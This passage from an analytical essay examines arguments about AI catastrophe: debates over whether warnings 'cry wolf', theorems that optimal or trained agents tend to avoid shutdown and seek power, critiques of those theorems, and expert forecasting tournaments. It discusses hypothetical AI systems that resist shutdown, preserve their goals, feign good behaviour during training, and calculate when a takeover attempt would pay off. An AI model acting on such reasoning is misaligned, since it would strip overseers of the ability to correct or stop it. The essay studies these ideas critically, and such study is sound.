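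Alexander then admitted that people on his own side argue the same way, and that he had liked it when they did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often tells the story of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell uses it to warn against assuming that superintelligence is impossible. But Alexander conceded that the story proves only that an expert was once wrong to call something impossible. Experts have also been right to call things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

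A single example can refute only a claim of certainty, and few people on either side make one. Even a hundred examples are weak evidence of how often warnings fail if the person who collected them was looking for failures. Collections of ignored dangers have the same problem. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has a chapter on lead in petrol, and the agency's first volume on early warnings contained only cases where governments had acted too late. Hansen and Tickner tried to correct that with their count. It comes closer than Alexander thought possible to the comparison he wanted, but it covers only regulated risks to health and the environment.

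Coffee was also a poor example of a false alarm. Kings worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and Alexander notes that people did use them to organise the Glorious Revolution in England and the French Revolution.

### Did AI safety advocates cry wolf?

Some critics make the more specific charge that people who warn about AI have already made failed predictions. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock, who considers their predictions wrong "nearly without exception". Jones (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on the website of a campaign against AI harms. He thinks companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, and he lists failed predictions by technology leaders, such as Bill Gates's 2004 promise that spam would disappear within two years.

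Gates's promise shows that technology executives are often overconfident, but it has nothing to do with AI catastrophe. Mock's criticism is partly about politics, since he thinks the people who warned about AI failed to foresee how the US government would behave. To show that they raised false alarms about the catastrophe itself, a critic would need examples of them predicting it by a date that has already passed.

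Many of the usual examples aren't failed doomsday predictions. OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared disinformation and other misuse, and it didn't predict extinction. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, which could still happen as late as 2043. Experts have also moved their estimates earlier, not later as a history of failed predictions would imply. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert estimate for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart.

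Critics have a stronger case when they point to demands for regulation. In 2023 the policy group The Future Society proposed strict rules, with a possible halt to development, for systems trained with at least 10²³ calculations. Companies had already released systems trained with that much computation without disaster. Proposing a rule is different from predicting a catastrophe, but people who hear the same urgent demand about one harmless system after another will reasonably start to discount it.

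Alexander defends repeated warnings in another essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. In his example, a doctor warns a patient that 100 milligrams of an experimental drug might not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens with 250 and then 500 milligrams. The patient stops listening, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander thinks warnings about larger and larger AI systems are like the doctor's. Each is a warning that the danger might begin at that size, so a safe result doesn't refute it.

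One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that the drug comparison assumes what it should prove. Every drug is toxic at some dose, but people disagree about whether AI becomes dangerous at any level of ability. The objection is fair, but the warnings can still have value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes catastrophic, and a 5% chance that it does so at each of the next ten steps in ability. After three safe steps, the chance that it ever becomes catastrophic has fallen from 50% to 41%, but the chance that it does so at the next step has risen from 5% to 5.9%, because three of the possible steps have been ruled out. Three safe steps are therefore a reason to worry less overall, but not to worry less about the next step.

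Alexander accepts that people should stop listening to some alarmists. He imagines a pundit who says before every election that a Republican victory will end American democracy. The danger doesn't grow with each election, so she has no excuse for her repeated failures. How fast people should stop trusting her depends on the probability she gives. They might start out thinking that her view and the view that there is practically no risk are equally likely. If she puts the chance at 90% each time, three Republican terms that democracy survives should cut their trust in her from 50% to about 0.1%. If she had said 2%, it would fall only to 48.5%.

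Some people now attach deadlines to their claims about AI. According to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, and Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable". The article criticises journalists for assuming that the people who build the technology must know best.

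Mueller predicts that if humanity is still here in ten years, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction will say that they were 90% right. Ten safe years would barely count against them. Someone who initially thought Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% were equally likely to be right would still give Hubinger's figure a 47% chance. But if someone gave a 10% chance to each of fifty unrelated disasters and none happened, that would be strong evidence against those forecasts, because the chance of that result would be only 0.5% if they were right. Coxon's claim is harder to score than Hubinger's because Coxon said "could" without giving a probability.

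## What theorems about hypothetical agents prove

Past cases can't establish how a superintelligence would behave, so some researchers have tried to deduce its behaviour from very general assumptions about agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach goals. Some of their papers have titles that sound like forecasts, such as "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power". A proof that almost any capable agent would try to take control would give the forecast view a firmer basis than Carlsmith's six estimated probabilities.

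A theorem like this could fail to support a forecast because its proof contains a mistake, its assumptions don't fit the AI systems people build, or its conclusion is too weak to imply a catastrophe. For example, a valid proof that a perfectly rigid beam will hold a lorry doesn't show that a wooden bridge will. The main critics of the power-seeking theorems dispute the assumptions and what the conclusions imply, not the proofs.

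### The same means to different ends

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Bostrom's list includes staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this thesis, called instrumental convergence, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the book's online material, compares these shared aims to refuelling, since almost all drivers have to stop for fuel, whatever their destination.

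Bostrom combined this with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. Even an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi could then come into conflict with people over computers. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives a simpler example. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they will compete for it.

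These examples make it plausible that power is often useful, but they don't show how many goals would favour seeking it. The theorems are meant to answer that question.

### Rooms, rewards and shutdown

The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021). It concerns an agent in a world with a finite number of states, or situations. Each action moves the agent from one state to another, and each state gives it a reward. The agent knows exactly how this world works and always follows the plan with the highest total reward.

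A discount factor, γ, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 in total. If γ is 0.5, the same rewards are worth only 2. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.

A simplified version of the paper's main example has one room and a shutdown state. The agent can enter the room, which has two spots, A and B, and then stay in either spot or move between them forever. Or it can shut down permanently. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

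Turner and his co-authors define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward from the best plan starting in state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

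After shutdown the agent receives the same reward at every step, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. In the room it can stay forever in the better of two spots, so its power is higher, at 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers.

Those figures depend on how the example generates rewards. To avoid that dependence, Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and look at every way of shuffling them among the states. The table shows every shuffle of the rewards 1, 2 and 3 for a very patient agent.

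| Reward for shutdown | Reward for spot A | Reward for spot B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

The room is best in four of the six shuffles, and in this sense avoiding shutdown is best for "most" goals. The proof pairs each shuffle where shutdown is best with one where the room is best, by swapping shutdown's reward with spot A's. Shutdown therefore can't be best in more than half of the shuffles. If the room had 99 spots and all the rewards differed, shutdown would be best in 1 of every 100 shuffles.

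By the general theorem, if one choice leads to a copy of every option another offers, at least as many shuffles of the rewards favour the first choice as the second. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while one who escapes can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour escaping, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

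More power doesn't always make a choice better. In another of the paper's examples, one path leads to three prizes, while a shorter path leads to two of them. The longer path gives the agent more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But if each prize is equally likely to be the best, the shorter path is the right choice two times out of three, because it reaches the best prize sooner.

Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also wrote that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent AI would seek power.

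### Agents that people might train

No real system always finds the best plan. Turner and his co-authors point out that some sequence of actions would lead you to buy a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. An agent that always picks the best plan has power in this odd sense.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly or sees everything. It requires only that the agent is "retargetable", roughly meaning that changing its goal can change what it does. A taxi is retargetable because the passenger can send it somewhere else by giving a different address. If 90 of a town's 100 addresses are across the river, the taxi will cross the bridge for most addresses, even if the driver takes bad routes.

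Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered how training affects an agent's goals. Many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. An agent whose goal was to get the coin would have behaved the same way in training as one whose goal was to reach the end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent went to the end instead.

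Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns a goal at random from all those that fit its behaviour in training. They then place it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training did not determine the rewards of these new states, so shuffling those rewards among the states produces another goal that fits the training equally well.

Suppose shutting down is best under one such goal, and suppose we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a place the agent can keep revisiting. In this model, the agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward for the place on every visit. If γ is 0.9, and the agent reaches the place on its fifth step and returns every five steps, the visits are together worth 1.6 times as much as a single visit on the first step, so carrying on is now better than shutting down.

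If there are n places like this, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. With nine places, that is 90%.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like future work to relax. One is that rewards are never negative. This matters because an agent that lost a point at every step until it shut down would score highest by shutting down at once. They also assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

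Krakovna and Kramar's most doubtful assumption is that the agent learns a random goal, as their CoinRun example shows. An agent with random rewards for new levels would have had no particular reason to run to the end. The real agent did so because it had learned the wrong simple pattern. Still, Krakovna and Kramar show that an agent can perform perfectly in training and have goals that would lead it to resist shutdown later.

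### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's 2026 paper distinguishes three easily confused claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second, which is stronger, is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe requires the third and strongest claim, that these agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

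Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that gaining power can mean giving up other things. Being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without wiping out all its rivals if it gives even modest weight to the welfare of people abroad.

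The theorems mostly support the weakest of Thorstad's three claims. In Turner and colleagues' paper, having power means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense. Thorstad also notes that shutdown avoidance belongs to a later stage of the argument for catastrophe. Shutdown avoidance helps explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the AI would try to do so.

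One agent can gain power without reducing another's. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. People compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

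Thorstad is right that a theorem about shutdown is far from showing that AI would cause a catastrophe. But a system that resisted shutdown would already have taken away people's power to correct it. Detecting and disabling dangerous systems is one of the main ways humanity might survive, so even this limited result would matter if it applied to real AI.

### Counting goals and predicting them

Thorstad tests the counting argument by supposing that developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland has eight states, the room has two and all the rewards differ, a patient agent would prefer Dreamland in 80% of shuffles of the rewards. By the original theorem's reasoning, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland and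 remain harmless.

A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger would be easy to fix. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad finds this reply reasonable, but it gives up the counting argument, because the result would then depend on how the agent values the states rather than on how many there are.

Krakovna and Kramar's fraction has the same weakness. Describing a room as 99 places instead of nine raises the guaranteed share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown from 90% to 99%, although the room hasn't changed.

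Dreamland is a weaker objection to the informal argument for instrumental convergence. A robot that wanted to deliver coffee would refuse to enter Dreamland, however many kinds of sheep it contained, because nobody there needs coffee. Goals about the outside world often give an agent a reason to keep running. But this argument depends on what goals the agent has, and the theorem's count was supposed to remove that dependence.

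Thorstad's other main objection is that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about what it will do. Suppose Thorstad can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would lead him to rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, the share of shuffles that favour a crime would rise from half to three-quarters. But he would be no more likely to commit one, because his genes and upbringing did not give him values at random.

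Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They noted that some shuffles might be more likely than others, and that developers usually try to specify good rewards. In the taxi example, the theorem counts addresses, but a forecast depends on where the passengers want to go. If most of them live on the near side of the river, the taxi will rarely cross the bridge.

Human upbringing usually produces people who don't rob old ladies, but the two sides disagree about whether AI training reliably produces comparable values, which weakens Thorstad's analogy. He thinks a superintelligence would need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would care.

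Pessimists therefore need an argument about training, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers one. A misaligned system that behaved well in training to avoid penalties would earn high rewards, and training would strengthen the goals that led it to behave well. If this happened often, dangerous goals could be common in trained systems regardless of their share of all possible goals.

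Optimists also have arguments about training. People may seek power partly because evolution often favoured those who did. Carlsmith points out that nothing in evolution deliberately selected against power-seeking, whereas developers can deliberately train against it. Both sides need experiments to find out how well that works, because counting goals can't show it.

### What random desires favour

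Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random, and asks which choices she would be likely to make. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a random value, independent of the others. For any two actions with different expected results, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second.

When there are more than two options, Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action that could lead to many different outcomes averages their values, so its overall value is usually middling. An action with one certain outcome might be terrible or wonderful, which gives it a better chance of being the best option. The effect can be small. In his example with three actions, Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

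She also tends to favour actions that leave her more choices later. Suppose she sees ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a 90% chance she will wait on the first day, because nine of the ten prizes come later.

Finally, Sia often prefers to keep her desires as they are. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first prize. Two of the three possible endings involve keeping her desires, so if each ending is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps them two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes this part of Bostrom's list on different grounds, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

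Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. A preference for having more choices can even endanger the agent. Suppose an agent with random desires can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent that sticks to its plans will be much more likely to play.

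This seems to conflict with Turner and colleagues' theorem because the two models treat shutdown differently. In their example, everything after shutdown is one state with one reward. Sia can care about what happens after she is shut down, so her shutdown can lead to many different outcomes, some of which may be exactly what she wants.

The tendencies Gallow finds can also conflict. In a reply to objections, he noted that a path with more choices ahead is often less predictable, and said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given decision. He also can't rule out dangerous choices, because when Sia chooses among three actions, each has at least a 25% chance of being picked, even if one of them is an attack on humanity.

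Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but gives only weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. His result is a good objection to the claim that almost any random goal would lead an AI to seek power. It is less relevant to an AI trained to make money or run a factory, because the desires of such a system are unlikely to be randomly distributed over every possible future. He accepts that his way of assigning probabilities to desires is open to challenge, but asks critics what they would use instead.

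### More power without a complete ranking

Tarsney defends part of the original idea against Gallow and against an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In his model, an agent makes a series of choices, possibly with chance events in between, and cares about the final outcome. There are no rewards at each step and no discounting. He assumes that the agent's goals are random, in that each outcome is equally likely to be the one it likes.

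In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. Suppose one train ticket lets a traveller go to Paris or Rome, and another ticket at the same price also lets her go to Madrid. Each city is equally likely to be her favourite. If her favourite is Madrid, she takes the second ticket. Otherwise, she tosses a coin to choose between the tickets. The probability that she picks the ticket that gives her more power is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or 2/3.

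Tarsney proves that, in general, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a strictly larger set of possibilities. He also proves that if one position includes everything another offers and lets the agent shift the odds a little further in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will almost certainly choose it. Extra money or computing power might come close to giving an agent this kind of advantage, since either can help with almost any project.

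This gives some support to the items on Bostrom's list that Gallow doubts. An agent that survives can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, so survival adds options. An agent that learns something new can ignore it, so free information doesn't take options away. Gallow would answer that real options have drawbacks, and Tarsney agrees that few real choices give an agent more of everything.

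When options involve trade-offs, it may be impossible to say which gives the agent more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each.

| | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Agent satisfied by all outcomes except one | 100% chance of satisfaction | 92% |
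| Agent satisfied by only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first option, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what agents with random goals will choose, unless we know more about what those goals are like. In many real situations, we therefore could not use instrumental convergence to predict what an agent will choose.

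Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could do at least as well as in any other position, whatever it wanted. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be most useful for predicting what an agent would do if it had a good chance of taking complete control.

Even then, the agent has to consider what it would lose by failing. If it values complete control at 1, failure at 0 and its present situation at 0.6, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If it values its present situation at 0.95, that chance must be above 95%. An AI that people treated well, or one with modest goals, might never find the attempt worthwhile.

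This result fits Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast better than most of the others, because they also describe a system strong enough to take over. It would be much less relevant in a world with many powerful AI systems, companies and governments, where none had a realistic chance of complete control. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. He is unsure how hard it will be to train them to avoid seeking power, and says only that the idea of convergence contains some truth.

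### Does a capable agent have to maximise anything?

Tarsney and Gallow both assume that an agent maximises expected utility. Such an agent gives every outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption, and philosophers disagree about whether it would hold for advanced AI.

The usual defence of transitive preferences is that an agent without them can be exploited. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. If he will pay a penny for each swap he likes, a trader can take him from tea to juice to coffee and back to tea, leaving him three pence poorer with the same drink. Training that penalises losses might remove preferences like these, so a highly trained system would behave like a utility maximiser.

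Tarsney is sceptical of this argument and cites critical work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales. One gap in the argument is that the man with the drinks could avoid losing money by refusing to swap after the first round, without changing his preferences. A system could learn a similar rule without becoming a utility maximiser.

Even if advanced AI did maximise utility, that alone would not make it dangerous. A system that ranked obeying a shutdown order above all else would maximise utility by shutting down when ordered to. AI Impacts notes that utility maximisation leads to an interest in controlling everything "at least for many utility functions", so the danger depends on which function the system has. An agent whose utility depends on the state of the whole world is more worrying than one whose utility depends mainly on its own behaviour.

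Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power, so agents might still seek power more often than not. But developers know something about the systems they train and can try to make a dislike of power more likely. His argument works only if those efforts have no effect, or if we have no idea what effect they have.

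Turner came to doubt the approach behind his own theorem. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he called objective maximisation an unnatural way to think about the kind of AI people should want. He later concluded that his first paper encouraged a mistake by treating reward as what a trained system will pursue. Reward changes how a system behaves, but the system need not end up pursuing it. Similarly, a child praised for practising the piano may come to love music and stop caring about the praise.

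Turner has since written that this mistake led him to spend thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems that he should have spent elsewhere. In March 2024 he published the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He still finds the theorems interesting, and thinks the later paper with Tadepalli has a better chance of applying to real systems. His change of mind doesn't make the proofs wrong, but he and Thorstad, who approach the question differently, both think the weak point is the step from the theorem to trained systems.

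### From a proof to a probability

An AI does not need human-like drives to resist shutdown. Turner and colleagues' agent has no fear of death and no urge to dominate, but it avoids shutdown under most shuffles of its rewards because it can get more reward by continuing. This is a good answer to some sceptics' argument that people fear power-seeking AI because they imagine machines with human instincts.

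A company that expects its system to accept shutdown can't just say that the system has no reason to resist, because many goals would give it one. The company has to explain what in the training makes those goals unlikely. A pessimist who forecasts that the system will resist has to explain why training would fail to make them unlikely.

The theorem can't settle which of them is right. Suppose it shows that 90% of possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, and suppose training makes each goal that accepts shutdown w times as likely as each goal that doesn't. The chance that the trained system avoids shutdown is:

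0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1w)

If w is 1, the chance is 90%. If w is 100, it falls to about 8%, and if w is 1,000, to about 0.9%. If training has the opposite effect and w is 0.01, the chance rises to 99.9%. The theorem is true in all of these cases, so only evidence about training could show which value of w is realistic.

Model error also matters here because the theorem, though soundly proved, might not describe real AI. Even a reliable estimate of the chance that a system resists shutdown would not be enough to estimate the chance that it permanently disempowers humanity.

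## Whether anyone can forecast rare catastrophes

Superforecasters, who have a measured record of forecasting other events, might estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe better than guesswork, though no theorem can supply it. According to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), the research programme that identified them was designed to help intelligence analysts, so it used questions that would soon have answers. It was never meant to measure extreme risks. Nobody knew whether the same skill would work on human extinction, and in 2022 Tetlock and others organised a tournament to start finding out.

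### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made their first forecasts in private, then joined teams, explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, says in episode *#200* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the organisers paid prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates found most useful.

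The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used a method called reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a version in which skilled forecasters form separate teams and each team predicts the other's median answer. If one team predicts 2% and the other team's median is 1%, both can learn this within days. Teams that can't communicate should do best by working out what a careful forecaster would conclude, which usually means thinking carefully about the question. But two teams that share a mistake will also score well, and Karger and his co-authors accept that agreement doesn't guarantee truth.

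In the final forecasts, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports 6% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters. The two groups were proportionally closer on the chance that at least a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period, with specialists at 20% and superforecasters at 9%.

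Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates on AI closer together. Karger recalls that the AI specialists began at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. News about AI safety during those months may explain some of the change. In one exchange, an expert relied on an estimate from the philosopher Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

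*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. That fits this explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger will arrive only with much more capable systems. The worried participants also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. This is better evidence of a mistake because the organisers could check it, though the mistake was about people's opinions rather than about AI.

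The 3% figure also comes from AI specialists who were willing to spend months on a tournament, and they may not be typical of AI specialists. One reader of the tournament's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another noted that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

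Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Someone's view of AI risk may therefore depend partly on how fragile they think the world is, and technical discussion about AI would not change that belief.

### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

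| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they aren't independent tests. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence favours the specialists' forecasts by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, depending on which row represents it. Treating them as independent and multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1. The results also concern how capable AI would become, and someone who forecast that correctly could still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone.

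Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Specialists had expected faster change than superforecasters did in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

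Individual forecasters, though, did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even it did not clearly beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen. A rule that always predicts no change would also be right about human extinction every year until extinction happened, so its success is little evidence of how large that risk is.

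The most important result for the AI debate is that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. The worried participants' record therefore gives sceptics no reason to dismiss them as bad forecasters, but it doesn't show that they are right about extinction either. Karger had expected something like this, pointing out that the start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people who expect very different futures may make similar forecasts for the next two years.

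More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but some older evidence about longer forecasts already exists. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists, though they did not do better on every subject. This is a reason not to assume that generalists will beat specialists on AI. But the result may not carry over to AI, because the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, and several countries had already acquired nuclear weapons by 1988.

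### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group of people chosen because they disagreed. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven AI specialists who were concerned about the risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism recommended the concerned specialists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

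The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

These numbers are for a narrower outcome than the term "existential catastrophe" usually covers. The project counted extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It would not have counted a future in which billions of people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control to AI.

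Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

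The effect is so small partly because the sceptics thought such a finding unlikely. Karger says they gave it a chance of about 1%, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That scenario therefore contributes 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, to their 0.1% total. If 2030 arrives without the finding, their estimate should fall only to about 0.09%.

The forecast view needs an earlier event to test its predictions about 2100, but twenty-two people spent weeks looking for one and found nothing that they expected to settle much of their disagreement, which came from more basic differences. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

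The two sides agreed more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. These outcomes are broader than the catastrophe in the original question, so the figures aren't directly comparable with 0.12% and 20%. But timing was clearly a large part of the dispute, since the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

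Some sceptics held something close to the tail-risk view. One wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying "both … easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The median sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe at about an eighth of that 1%, so others in the group might not have agreed.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting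 Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' median answers.

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The question covers deaths caused by AI, whether or not misalignment is the reason. It includes disasters from which humanity would recover, and leaves out a permanent loss of human control that kills few people. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of existential risk from misalignment, and such an estimate could be higher or lower.

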